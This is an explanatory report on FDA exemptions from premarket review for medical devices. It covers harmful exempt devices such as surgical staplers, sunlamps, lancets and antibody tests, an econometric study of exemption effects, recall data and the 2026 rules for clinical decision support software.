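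The exemption for gloves had already taken effect, so reversing it took longer. The FDA invited comments and received eight, all in favour of review. It restored the requirement that July in a final order, also titled *Medical Devices; Class I Surgeon's and Patient Examination Gloves* (2021), and gave companies until August 25 to comply.

### What a clean record can mean

The number of reports that a regulator can expect for a device is roughly:

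Reports = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms that people report

Suppose doctors use a device 1,000 times a year, it harms one patient in 500, and people report one harm in twenty. Over ten years it will harm about 20 patients and produce about one report. A much safer device could easily have the same record. A low number of reports may mean that harm is rare, that few people use the device, or that few people report problems with it.

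Even if a regulator knew exactly how often devices caused harm under review, an exemption could change that rate. *HHS' proposed 510(k) exemption proves the need for regulatory science* (Craven, 2021) summarises a commentary in which Jochen Lennerz, a pathologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues argued that the devices in the 2021 proposal might have clean records partly because the FDA had reviewed them.

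This argument could rule out every exemption, because a bad record would show that a device needs review and a good record would show that review is working. Avoiding this problem requires evidence that distinguishes between the possible explanations for a device's record. Sales figures or insurance claims can show how many people use a device. Researchers can compare hospital records with MAUDE to estimate how much goes unreported.

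The FDA can use its own files to judge what review contributes. If staff have reviewed hundreds of submissions for a device type and almost never found a dangerous fault, review is probably not catching much. This evidence is not conclusive, since some manufacturers may test more carefully because they expect a review.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing products that had been through review with similar products that had not, as HHS attempted in 2021. For gloves, HHS would have had to find out which were new to the market and how many people wore them. It could then have bought samples of both kinds and tested them for leaks, without waiting for anyone to file a report.

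## Which exempt devices later proved harmful, and how was it discovered?

The FDA exempted surgical staplers, sunlamps and blood lancets from review for about twenty years or more, then ended the exemptions when the evidence of harm became hard to dismiss. In March 2020 it also let companies sell Covid-19 antibody tests without authorization, and it tightened that policy seven weeks later. Because these are all cases that went wrong, they can't show how often exemptions do harm, only what kind of evidence exposes a harmful exemption and how long it can take to correct.

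### Surgical staplers

A surgical stapler for internal use cuts through tissue, such as bowel or a blood vessel, and seals the cut edges with rows of metal staples, which is quicker than sewing by hand. If the staples don't close properly, the patient may bleed heavily within minutes, or the bowel may leak into the abdomen over the following days.

In June 1988, the FDA put staplers in class I as a "manual surgical instrument for general use," in a rule covering 51 types of surgical device. Surgeons had already used staplers for many years, and the agency believed that general controls were enough, according to its *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019). In April 1989 it clarified that instruments in this category were exempt if they used the same materials as those on sale before the 1976 law. In December 1994 it exempted 148 class I device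 types, including staplers, because it judged that reviewing them would not advance its public health mission.

Long use was a reasonable argument for exempting simple instruments, but a weaker one for staplers, which have several parts that must work together. Both the device and its uses also kept changing. By 2019 the "manual" category included powered staplers, and surgeons had come to rely on staplers for a growing number of minimally invasive operations. An FDA official quoted by RAPS gave that growth as one reason for the eventual change in regulation. FDA staff could have reconsidered the exemption in 1998, when they went through class I looking for device types to keep under review, but they kept surgeon's gloves under review and left staplers exempt.

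The staples were in class II and their makers had to file 510(k)s, so for three decades the FDA reviewed the staples but not the staplers that bend them into shape.

In March 2019 the FDA wrote to doctors about the risks of internal staplers and staples. Between January 2011 and March 2018 it had received more than 41,000 individual reports about them, including over 32,000 malfunctions, more than 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths. In 159 of the deaths, the staple line had opened or the staples were malformed. Another 53 patients bled during surgery and 47 developed sepsis. The staplers came from many manufacturers, and the FDA saw no distinct differences between them in the causes of death, so the problem was probably not limited to one product.

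Even this count was far from complete. According to the letter, the agency had received "many more device malfunction reports" by another route (Mulero, 2019, *FDA Flags 41,000 Adverse Event Reports Linked to Surgical Staplers, Staples*).

### Where the missing reports went

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for similar failures and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either had a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. He published an article about the problem in 2013. In March 2019, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, published by Kaiser Health News, explained why his search had found nothing. Manufacturers had been sending most of their stapler reports to a database that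 only the FDA could see.

The arrangement, called alternative summary reporting, let a manufacturer with the FDA's permission send a periodic spreadsheet instead of individual reports about well-known problems with a particular device. Reports of deaths still had to go into MAUDE. The FDA also called these permissions exemptions, but they lifted a reporting duty, not premarket review. It granted 108 of them from 1997 onward, according to Jeffrey Shuren, the head of its device center, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* (2019).

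The FDA had a sensible reason for starting the programme. Larry Kessler, a former official who helped create it, told Kaiser Health News that about 15 people had been reading thousands of reports a month, many almost identical. With a spreadsheet, they could look for new problems or sudden increases in old ones. Staplers were an early choice because they malfunctioned so often, and reports of those malfunctions were then moved out of public view.

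The FDA published the list of devices in the programme when it began, but later stopped. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of the programme. In 2016, manufacturers filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database.

In May 2019, the FDA told its advisers that it had received more than 56,000 undisclosed malfunction reports between 2011 and 2018. These reports brought the total for staplers and staples to nearly 110,000, according to Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* (2019). In June, Shuren announced that the FDA had withdrawn the last permissions, held by 13 manufacturers, and published the old data. A newer programme still allows manufacturers to summarise some malfunctions, but the summaries appear in MAUDE and cannot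 cover deaths or serious injuries. The FDA says makers of internal staplers cannot use the programme.

The way people filed reports also hid the problem. Most of the 41,000 individual reports were under the product code for staples, which were subject to review, although the FDA believes that the exempt stapler was mainly responsible for many of them. A surgeon who searched for staplers would have missed these reports and could have thought the device was safer than it was. Anyone who chooses exemptions by counting reports for each product code, as HHS did in 2021, could easily make the same mistake.

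But the FDA had all of these reports. In 2004 one of its officials, S. Lori Brown, published an article on stapler failures in a surgical journal. She had found more than 5,100 reports in the first 28 months of summary reporting, along with 112 publicly reported deaths between 1994 and 2001, which she called a "reason for concern." The FDA did not propose to reclassify staplers until 15 years later, and missing data can't explain that delay. It seems more likely that staff had come to see stapler failures as a familiar complication of surgery, and that the people who might have pressed them to act did not know how many failures there were.

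### What the stapler reports prove

None of these reports proves that a stapler caused a death. Surgeons use staplers on very sick patients, and the FDA pointed out that similar complications can follow hand sewing. The physical evidence may also disappear. In 2013 a woman bled to death during an operation to remove a benign growth from her liver. Her surgeon testified that the stapler had malfunctioned, but someone had thrown it away after the operation. The manufacturer argued that her husband could not prove a specific defect, and later settled the family's claims for $250,000.

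The 30 clinical studies that the FDA reviewed are better evidence, because they also counted the patients for whom nothing went wrong. The share of patients whose stapler malfunctioned ranged from 0 to 19.2%, with a median of 1.8%. About three-quarters of malfunctions had no major consequences, but about 14% led to a haemorrhage. Multiplying the median by that 14% suggests that a malfunction causes a haemorrhage in roughly one patient in 400, though this estimate is uncertain because the studies vary so much.

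In one study of 1,174 liver operations, patients whose stapler malfunctioned lost more blood and had higher odds of complications and death. Difficult operations may make both malfunctions and poor outcomes more likely. That would explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, since an open staple line can itself cause bleeding.

Misuse is harder to measure. Investigators identified user error as a contributing factor in only 11 of the 366 deaths, but the FDA considers both misuse and malfunction to be root causes. The two are difficult to tell apart afterwards because a surgeon who chooses staples too short for thick tissue may cause the same leak as a faulty stapler, and an unclear label may have led to that choice.

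An advisory panel unanimously supported reclassification in May 2019. The FDA's final order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), moved internal staplers into class II on October 8, 2021. Manufacturers already selling unreviewed staplers had 180 days before the FDA would start enforcing the new rules. Staplers for closing skin remain exempt.

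The special controls address both faults and misuse. Manufacturers must show that the staples form properly in the thickest and thinnest tissue they are meant for, and that the staple line holds. They must also test whether clinicians can choose and use the device correctly from its label. The label must rule out stapling dead or fragile tissue, warn against use on the aorta and explain how to control bleeding if the stapler fails. Powered staplers also need tests of their software and electrical safety. The panel discussed a patient registry, which would have helped measure how often staplers fail, but its members disagreed about whether it was needed and the FDA did not require it.

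### Sunlamps

Sunlamps, the ultraviolet lamps in tanning beds, were also in class I and exempt. The exemption probably dates from the early or mid-1990s, since manufacturers later complained that the cleared lamps available for comparison were about twenty years old. Sunlamps may have been exempted because they already had to meet a separate radiation standard, which the FDA first published in 1979.

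Adverse-event reports were unlikely to reveal the main harm from tanning beds. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, usually appears years after exposure, and most patients have also spent time in the sun, so a doctor who finds a tumour has little reason to report a particular tanning bed.

Epidemiologists found the evidence by comparing people who had used sunlamps with people who had not. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) pooled such studies and found that people who first used a sunlamp before age 35 had a 75% higher risk of melanoma than people who had never used one, according to the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2014). The increase is relative, so if 4 in 1,000 people would otherwise have developed melanoma, the number would rise to 7.

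The FDA received more than 2,500 comments on its plan to reclassify sunlamps. Many supported it, but some said that IARC's data did not separate the effects of indoor tanning from those of sunlight. The FDA conceded that the two can be hard to separate for any one person, but replied that researchers could still compare people by whether and how often they had used a sunlamp, and that two other pooled analyses had also found a link. That is a good answer, though people who like tanning beds may also sunbathe more, and no study of this kind can fully correct for that.

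Another commenter claimed that melanoma had become rarer among women as indoor tanning grew more popular. The FDA showed that the rate had risen from 7.44 per 100,000 in 1975 to 19.30 in 2010. But these figures don't show that sunlamps caused the increase, since holidays, clothing and medical screening also changed over the same period.

An advisory panel recommended stricter regulation of sunlamps in March 2010. The FDA proposed it in May 2013 and issued the final order in June 2014, moving sunlamps to class II. Manufacturers had until August 2015 to submit a 510(k) for any product they wanted to keep selling. Tanning beds must now carry a boxed warning that people under 18 should not use them. Some panel members had wanted an age limit, but the FDA can restrict a device's use only through a separate, slower process.

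### Blood lancets

A blood lancet is a small blade for pricking a finger, most often to test the blood sugar of someone with diabetes. The FDA had classified and exempted lancets in the same rules as staplers, under the same heading, "manual surgical instrument for general use."

Lancets are simple blades, and the serious danger came from sharing them. Some have a reusable base with a replaceable blade, and blood left on the base can infect the next patient even if a nurse changes the blade every time. In August 2010 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned against using a lancet on more than one person. They said that reports of infections, mostly hepatitis B, from shared fingerstick and blood-testing devices had been increasing for 10 to 15 years. That November, in *Blood Lancet Labeling*, the FDA recommended that manufacturers label reusable lancets for use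 on only one patient.

A recommendation is not binding, and the FDA took much longer to change the rules. An advisory panel met in June 2013, and the agency published its proposal in March 2016 and its final order in November 2021. That order, *Medical Devices; General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Blood Lancets* (2021), moved the three types of lancet for a single patient to class II, and moved lancets for multiple patients straight from exempt class I to class III. Makers of the class III lancets had 30 months to apply for premarket approval, according to the FDA bulletin *Reclassification of Blood Lancet Devices as Class II and III*.

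The FDA was stricter about lancets meant for use on more than one patient because it did not think instructions would be enough. It wanted a device that could not fire again until someone had disinfected it, since staff in places such as assisted living homes may have little training or supervision.

About 150 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Several objected that the evidence of infection came from professional care and had little bearing on people who prick their own fingers at home. The FDA agreed that the evidence came from professional care but argued that the risks exist in any setting, because blood can pass between a patient and a caregiver, and microbes can grow on a dirty base and infect even its only user. The argument about caregivers is convincing, but the one about a lone user seems weaker because it rests on what could happen rather than on recorded infections.

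The agency also received more than 3,100 reports about lancets between January 2015 and May 2021, most of them about malfunctions. People described blades that stuck them by accident, failed to retract or broke off in a finger. These faults can happen anywhere, including at home. But some people with diabetes prick a finger several times a day, so 3,100 reports in more than six years may be a very low rate.

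### Covid-19 antibody tests

An antibody test looks for signs of a past infection in the blood. On March 16, 2020, the FDA announced that it would not object if companies sold Covid-19 antibody tests without emergency authorization, a faster review used in crises. Companies had to check their tests' accuracy themselves, notify the FDA and state that the agency had not reviewed the tests. The FDA was choosing not to enforce a requirement rather than granting a formal exemption. It wanted to make tests available quickly, and it did not intend antibody tests to be the sole basis for diagnosing a current infection.

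Companies put well over a hundred tests on the market that spring. Some were inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their tests. On May 4 the agency told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization within ten business days. It also set minimum levels of accuracy. A test should detect at least 90% of people who had antibodies and return a negative result for at least 95% of those who did not.

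Even a test that meets both minimums can mislead people when infection is rare. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had Covid-19. The test will correctly identify 45 of them, but it will also give false positives to about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the positive results will be wrong. A test that correctly gives a negative result to only 85% of uninfected people will produce about 143 false positives. Someone who wrongly believes they are immune may stop taking precautions.

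The federal government had the National Cancer Institute check tests against blood samples whose antibody status was known. In June 2020 the FDA revoked its authorization of Chembio's test because of poor accuracy. FDA staff had reviewed that test in April, so a hurried review did not guarantee accuracy either. In 2021, senior FDA officials acknowledged that the March policy had been flawed.

The FDA could correct this mistake quickly for three reasons. A laboratory with the right samples can measure a test's accuracy in days. The notification rule gave the agency a list of sellers. And because the agency had only announced that it would not enforce a requirement, it could change course with a new announcement. To reclassify staplers, by contrast, it had to publish a proposal, convene a panel and consider public comments.

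### Which harms could review have caught?

| Device | Years without review | Source of the signal | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical staplers for internal use | 1989–2021 | Injury reports in the FDA's own files, which journalists brought to light; clinical studies | Class II, with performance and usability tests | 17 years from an FDA official's article |
| Sunlamps | Probably early or mid-1990s to 2014 | Cancer epidemiology | Class II, with a warning for under-18s | 4 years from the panel's advice |
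| Blood lancets | 1989–2021 | Infections in healthcare settings | Class II for one patient, class III for several | 11 years from the first joint warning |
| Covid-19 antibody tests | March–May 2020 | Laboratory checks and false marketing claims | Authorization, with minimum accuracy | 7 weeks from the start of the policy |

Premarket review would most plausibly have caught the bad antibody tests. They were flawed from the first day of sale, and a reviewer with about a hundred reliable blood samples could have found the worst of them. The Chembio case suggests the reviewer would have needed independent results, not just the company's own.

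A reviewer could have found some of the lancet blades that failed to retract. The infections depended on how people used the device, so to prevent them, someone would have had to foresee that busy staff would share it. A reviewer who asked how to clean the reusable base might have thought of this. But the FDA had no special controls for lancets then, and a 510(k) would mainly have compared each new lancet with an older one that had the same problem.

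Review before sale could have caught some of the stapler failures but not others. Testing on thick and thin tissue could have exposed a poor design, and testing with surgeons could have exposed a confusing label. Rare faults are harder to find. If a stapler fails once in 1,000 firings, a manufacturer that fires it 300 times has only about a 26% chance of seeing a failure. Review before sale would also miss a defective part in a batch made years later. Parts that did not meet specifications were among the most common reasons for the 168 recalls of staplers and staples between 2002 and 2018. Many staples failed to close even though staples were subject to review the whole time, but the unreviewed staplers may have been to blame.

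Review would probably have helped least with sunlamps, which harmed people even when they worked as intended. Even under the 2014 order, a manufacturer can use an older exempt sunlamp as its predicate. A reviewer in 1995 would have compared a new tanning lamp with an old one, found that they gave off about the same radiation, and cleared the new one.

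## Did exempt devices become more dangerous on average?

The device types that the FDA chose to exempt probably did not become more dangerous on average. The best evidence comes from Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, who studied about 120 device types that lost the 510(k) requirement in the 1990s. Afterwards, people filed fewer reports of serious harm about these devices than would be expected from the records of comparable devices. Rogers concludes that exemption made them safer, but that is harder to accept because the numbers are very small and the FDA was expanding its collection of reports in the same years.

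### How Rogers made the comparison

In 1996 and 1998, the FDA exempted makers of these device types from filing 510(k)s. The types include hospital beds, ventilator tubing and many laboratory tests. Rogers describes them all as moving from class II to class I, although those on the 1998 list legally stayed in class II.

He also studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from class III to class II on its own initiative, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. Makers still had to file 510(k)s for these devices, so the moves were not exemptions.

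His method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose reports about an exempted type rise from 4 a year to 6, while reports about a similar type whose status did not change rise from 5 to 10. Something else, such as wider use or more diligent reporting, presumably raised both numbers. Reports rose by 2 for the exempted type and by 5 for the other, so the estimated effect of exemption is 3 fewer reports a year. The method assumes that reports would have risen by the same amount for both types without the exemption. Researchers usually check this by comparing the trends in reports before the exemption, and Rogers found that they were similar.

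Rogers's version is "stacked" because the FDA exempted device types in different years. He built a separate dataset for each type, containing only suitable comparisons, and then combined the datasets to estimate an average effect. This avoids comparing, for example, a type exempted in 1998 with one exempted in 1996, whose makers were still adjusting to their own exemption.

He used three comparison groups:

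- **Matched types.** For each exempted type, Rogers found the two types with the most similar records over the previous five years. Some candidates still needed a 510(k) and others were already exempt. He prefers this group.
- **Types with similar uses.** These treat similar conditions and seem about as risky. For example, he compared daily-wear contact lenses with extended-wear lenses, which stayed in class III.
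- **Types that the FDA changed later.** For the exemptions, these were types that lost the 510(k) requirement only in late 2019. The FDA eventually judged them suitable too, so they may resemble the earlier ones.

### What happened after the change

The table shows Rogers's estimates for the exempted types, in reports per type per year. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

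| Outcome | Average before exemption | Effect, against matched types | Effect, against similar uses | Effect, against types exempted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations | 0.14 | −1.77* | −1.12* | −3.39 |
| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | −0.65 | −0.14 | −7.08* |
| Deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

Every estimate is negative. Rogers puts the reduction in hospitalizations at 61–71%, and calls a reduction of 40–70% in deaths "suggestive."

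The fall of 1.77 hospitalizations a year can exceed the starting level of 0.14 because it is measured against what would have happened if the exempted types had followed the comparison types, whose reports rose steeply. Rogers's percentages imply that an exempted type had about 0.7 hospitalization reports a year after the change, compared with about 2.5 if it had followed the matched types. Hospitalization reports about the exempted types therefore rose about fivefold. For deaths, the same arithmetic gives about 0.2 reports a year both before and after the change.

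Exemption also seems to have attracted competitors. The number of new firms filing patents for these device types rose by 72%. Rogers estimates that prices of related outpatient procedures fell by about 27% (he reports 32%, which is on a logarithmic scale). That estimate covers only 15 device types, which he matched to procedures using a language model. When professional medical coders did the matching, the estimated fall was about 13%. His price results have also changed between versions of the study. In an early 2023 article for ProMarket, he attributed a fall of roughly 35% to the moves from class III to class II, but he now finds almost no price change from those moves.

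More competition and lower prices could increase use, and therefore reports, even if each device is as safe as before. That would make exemption look worse than it was. Rogers could check this for the 15 types by dividing serious reports by the number of procedures. After this adjustment, the improvement was at least as large.

The results are less reassuring for the 12 types that moved from class III to class II, where hospitalization reports probably did increase. Compared with the matched types, reports rose by 2.97 a year from a base of 0.25. The other two comparison groups give almost the same estimates, 3.07 and 2.86. Those two estimates are not statistically significant, which is partly why Rogers describes the safety results for these 12 types as inconsistent, but all three are significant under another estimation method that he tried.

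It does not necessarily mean that each device became more dangerous. Rogers estimates that firms submitted about four times as many new devices of these types, so more patients were probably using them. He could not adjust for that because he could link too few types to insurance claims. His cost-benefit calculation counts about one extra death per type per year, though the range for deaths includes zero. He values this at $10.8 million, compared with $32 million in benefits from new inventions.

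### Did the devices change, or the reporting?

MAUDE began to include reports from hospitals and similar facilities in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, discussed an earlier version of the study in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. Fiedler pointed out that MAUDE added manufacturer reports just as the FDA exempted many of the device types that Rogers studied, and worried that this could distort the comparison.

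Suppose an exempted device type had 0.1 reports a year and a comparison type had 0.3, and both rates rose tenfold when manufacturers began reporting. Reports would rise by 0.9 a year for the exempted type and by 2.7 for the comparison type. A difference-in-differences estimate would show an improvement of 1.8 reports a year, about what Rogers found for hospitalizations, although neither device had changed.

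The expansion also weakens the check on earlier trends. When MAUDE contained few reports, a risky device type and a safe one could both have had almost none for years, so their similar records are weak evidence of how they would have compared later.

Rogers accepts that the expansion probably contributed to the large relative declines right after exemption. His best reply is to separate the reports by who filed them, much as Fiedler had suggested. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell relative to the comparison types. Manufacturers' reports alone show the same pattern, though less precisely.

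He also ran a version that estimates proportional changes, which would correctly find no effect in the invented example because counts for both types rose tenfold. In the real data, it estimates that hospitalizations fell by about 77% and deaths by about 71% relative to the matched types. This answers part of the objection, but the estimate would still be biased if the expansion multiplied reports about the comparison types by more than reports about the exempted types.

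Another possibility is that firms reported less once they were exempt. Rogers replies that they still had to report serious events and risked prosecution if they did not. That is reasonable, but reports can legally end up outside the public database, as happened with surgical staplers. Such reports would be missing from his data, and it is unclear which way their absence would shift the results.

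Fiedler also asked why the FDA had treated the exempted devices differently from their matched counterparts. If FDA staff kept a type under review because they knew of a danger that had not yet led to many reports, matching on past reports would miss it. Over the next twenty years, the riskier type would collect more reports, and the exempted type would seem to have improved by comparison. The comparison with types that have similar uses is less vulnerable to this problem, because Rogers did not choose those types for their low counts. It shows a smaller fall in hospitalizations, though still a large one.

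A few bad products could also move the averages, because 0.14 hospitalization reports a year is only about one report every seven years for each type. The estimated improvement has also varied. In slides for an earlier version, Rogers put the fall in severe events at 25%.

The absolute numbers may be better evidence than the estimated improvement. The FDA was collecting reports from more sources, yet the exempted device types still averaged only about 0.2 reported deaths per type per year. If exemption had commonly led to serious, visible harm, that number would probably have risen.

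An average can still hide a type of device with many deaths. At 0.2 reported deaths per type per year, 121 exempted types would have about 25 a year in total. Internal surgical staplers and their staples, which were not among these types, had about 50 reported deaths a year between 2011 and early 2018.

### Did lawsuits replace review?

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to firms' greater exposure to lawsuits after exemption. Before 1996, a firm whose class II device injured someone could often defeat a lawsuit by arguing that federal regulation of the device overrode state-law claims, a defence called preemption. The maker of an exempt device had no FDA clearance to support that argument, so it had more reason to make the device safer.

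Large firms had the most to lose from lawsuits because they have assets that a court can seize, whereas a small firm facing a huge award can go bankrupt and leave much of it unpaid. After exemption, the chance that a firm filed a patent emphasising safety rose by more than 150% among the largest firms and by less among smaller ones. Serious events also fell less among the smaller firms. This fits the liability explanation, but large firms may also have better engineers and more staff to check quality. Rogers also had asset data only for publicly traded companies, so even his "small" firms may have been much larger than a typical start-up.

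He also looked at a case in which exemption did not change liability. In 2015 more than 200 class II types lost the 510(k) requirement, probably through the FDA's non-enforcement policy of that summer. Manufacturers of most of these types already had little legal protection to lose. The Supreme Court had weakened that protection in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996. A 2008 decision restored some of it, but mainly for devices with special controls, which most of the 2015 types did not have.

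Rogers found no significant change in hospitalizations, life-threatening events or deaths after 2015, and no meaningful change in recalls. He takes this as evidence that liability caused the earlier improvement. We would also expect this result if the earlier improvement came mostly from the expansion of MAUDE, since the last expansion on Fiedler's list was in 1996. The 2015 result counts against the idea that exempt firms stop reporting, but it can't distinguish between liability and the expansion of MAUDE as the cause of the earlier improvement.

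The timing also casts doubt on the liability explanation. *Lohr* weakened the defence for all class II devices, including those Rogers used for comparison, in the same year as the first exemptions. Of the types he studied, 56 became exempt after 1996, when manufacturers had much less of the defence left to lose. Rogers wrote in his earlier slides that only class III devices kept the protection after 1996. Some courts still accepted the defence for class II devices, so exemption may have made a difference in some cases. But if lawsuits were the main cause, the types exempted in early 1996 should have improved more than those exempted in 1998. Rogers reports only a combined estimate, which can't show whether they did.

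The 2015 episode may be the more useful test for a regulator considering an exemption today, because neither the law nor the database changed much at the same time. Rogers could detect neither harm nor improvement. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. However, his adverse-event data end in 2019, too soon to show harm that takes many years to appear.

### Are older devices safer to exempt?

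Rogers also argues that exemption works better for mature devices. After doctors have used a type of device for decades, its makers know how it tends to fail and can often follow written standards, so a reviewer has less to discover.

To test this, he estimated the effect of the change separately for each device type and compared it with the type's age, counted from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission. He measured safety by the share of reports that involved serious harm, which depends less on how widely people use a device than the number of reports does. Younger types tended to become less safe after the change, and older types tended to become safer. The age at which the effect switched was about 30 years for moves from class III to class II and about 63 years for exemptions.

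The break-even age of 63 years is much less precise than it looks. In the analysis of exemptions, each extra decade of age lowers the share of serious reports by only about 0.3 percentage points, so an error of that size in the average effect would move the break-even age by ten years. The relationship with age is only weakly significant, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.29) when Rogers used a measure based on the number of serious events instead of their share.

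The relationship is steeper for the moves from class III to class II, but it is based on only 25 device types, including some for which companies had petitioned. The ages are also uncertain. Rogers used a language model to find many of them, and in a check against dates he had found by hand, the correlation was 0.76. Age is also an imperfect measure of how well people understand a device, as surgical staplers show.

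More than 80% of current class III types are over 30 years old, and a quarter of class II types are over 63 years old. Rogers sees many of these as candidates for lighter regulation, but his estimates come from types that the FDA had already picked out as relatively safe. Pacemakers are well over 30 years old, and the record of soft contact lenses gives no reason to think pacemakers could do without clinical trials. Fiedler thought the class III results were unlikely to apply to other class III devices, and he had some doubts about class II as well.

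Rogers argued in ProMarket that the FDA had been too cautious, because the more dangerous exempted types had improved the most. His 2025 analysis gives that claim little support. After he controlled for age and product category, a type's score on his version of the FDA's risk model was not significantly related to the change in its share of serious reports.

### What recalls can and can't show

Recalls are a useful check because they do not depend on how many people file reports in MAUDE. Rogers found that from about seven years after exemption, the exempted types had roughly half as many recalls as the matched types, a difference of about 0.5 per type per year. But his recall data begin in 2000, after the exemptions, so he could not check whether the two groups had similar recall rates before exemption.

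In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered most serious. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had reached the market through the lighter 510(k) review, 21 (19%) had premarket approval and 8 (7%) were exempt. The researchers concluded that the review process needed reform, because most of the devices had received the lighter review or none.

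These shares are weak evidence of how risky each route is, because far more devices take some routes than others. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin et al., 2021) followed devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017. Of the 232 that later had a recall in the most serious category, 216 (93%) had come through the 510(k) route. But the FDA had cleared 28,246 devices that way, so only 0.8% of them had such a recall, compared with 5.2% of the 310 devices with premarket approval.

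Dubin and colleagues did not include exempt devices, but we can estimate a rough recall rate for the earlier period. Manufacturers listed more than 50,000 devices with the FDA in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, and about 67% of them were exempt, according to *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office. (In 2016 the share was 63%, according to an earlier report with the same title as Sarata's.) Combining these figures with the recalls that Zuckerman and colleagues counted gives about 2 serious recalls per 10,000 listed devices that were exempt and about 60 per 10,000 that were not. The periods do not match exactly, and the FDA does not track how many units of each listed device are sold.

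Exempt devices have few serious recalls largely because the FDA exempts low-risk products such as reading glasses and not high-risk ones such as heart valves, so even an accurate rate would not show the effect of exemption. It would be equally misleading to conclude from these rates that review makes devices dangerous or from the shares that the 510(k) does.

The causes of the recalls are more informative. In *A Delicate Balance*, testimony to a Senate committee, Hall (2011) counted 118 of the most serious recalls over the same five years. Seven involved class I devices or devices whose route he could not determine. Six of the seven resulted from problems, mostly in manufacturing or sterilisation, that review before sale would not have caught, and one resulted from a design fault. Hall, a law professor, made the final decision about the cause of each recall. He also advised a coalition of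 companies with an interest in the 510(k) and ran a device start-up.

If his coding is right, review might have prevented at most one of the seven. But a recall happens only after someone finds a fault. According to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of the 3,934 recalls between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. An exempt device with a design fault that its maker never noticed would not appear in these counts.

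## What happened when medical software escaped review?

Some medical software has escaped both review and injury reporting, either because Congress removed it from the legal definition of a device in December 2016 or because the FDA chose not to enforce the rules. Most of what we know about such software comes from hospitals and researchers who chose to check it. They found serious faults in a widely used program for predicting sepsis. But much of the AI software that the FDA did review also reached the market with little clinical evidence.

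### When advice to a doctor is not a device

Clinical decision support is software that helps a health professional decide how to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Under the 21st Century Cures Act it is not a device if it meets four conditions, which two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out for developers:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of readings from a sensor.
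2. It works with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record, a clinical study or a practice guideline.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, or supports the professional in making a decision.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition provides the main argument for exempting this software from review, because a doctor who can see which guideline a recommendation came from, and has time to read that guideline, does part of a reviewer's job. The first condition excludes software that uses data a doctor can't easily check. For example, one blood sugar result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript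 of the FDA's text.

The FDA also looks at how urgent the decision is. People tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, and more so when they have no time to consider anything else. These examples from the guidance show where the FDA draws the lines:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists approved asthma drugs that suit a patient's record | Not a device | Meets all four conditions |
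| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | Rules not enforced, if only one option is appropriate | Gives a single answer, so it fails the third condition |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Regulated device | The doctor has too little time to check |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Regulated device | Gives a specific, urgent answer |
| Gives recommendations to patients or their carers | Device, though other policies leave some of it alone | The exclusion covers only advice to professionals |

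The policy in the second row was new in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA had accepted only software that offered a list of options, and critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one treatment. The complaint was fair, since adding options to a list doesn't make a doctor think harder. But Danzis and Dworkin (2026) note in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* that the FDA did not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The company makes that decision first, as it does with the limits on exemption for ordinary devices, and the FDA may never hear of it. The two lawyers also warn developers that a later administration could drop the policy.

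These changes got less scrutiny than a class II exemption does, because the FDA issued both January guidance documents, on decision support and wellness products, without first asking for comments. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call that unusual for changes of this size. The day after issuing them, the agency withdrew separate guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. When the FDA reissued the decision-support guidance on January 29, the text still referred developers to the withdrawn document as existing policy.

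### Blood pressure as a wellness feature

Whether a wellness product is exempt depends more on the maker's claims than on the technology. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that companies promote only for general health. A low-risk product does not pierce the skin, is not an implant, and uses no technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific controls. Sunlamps do not qualify because of the cancer risk. An app that tracks meals may claim to help people live well with type 2 diabetes, but not to treat it. The FDA does not intend to enforce any device rules for qualifying products, including the duty to report injuries. It adds that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or that it works.

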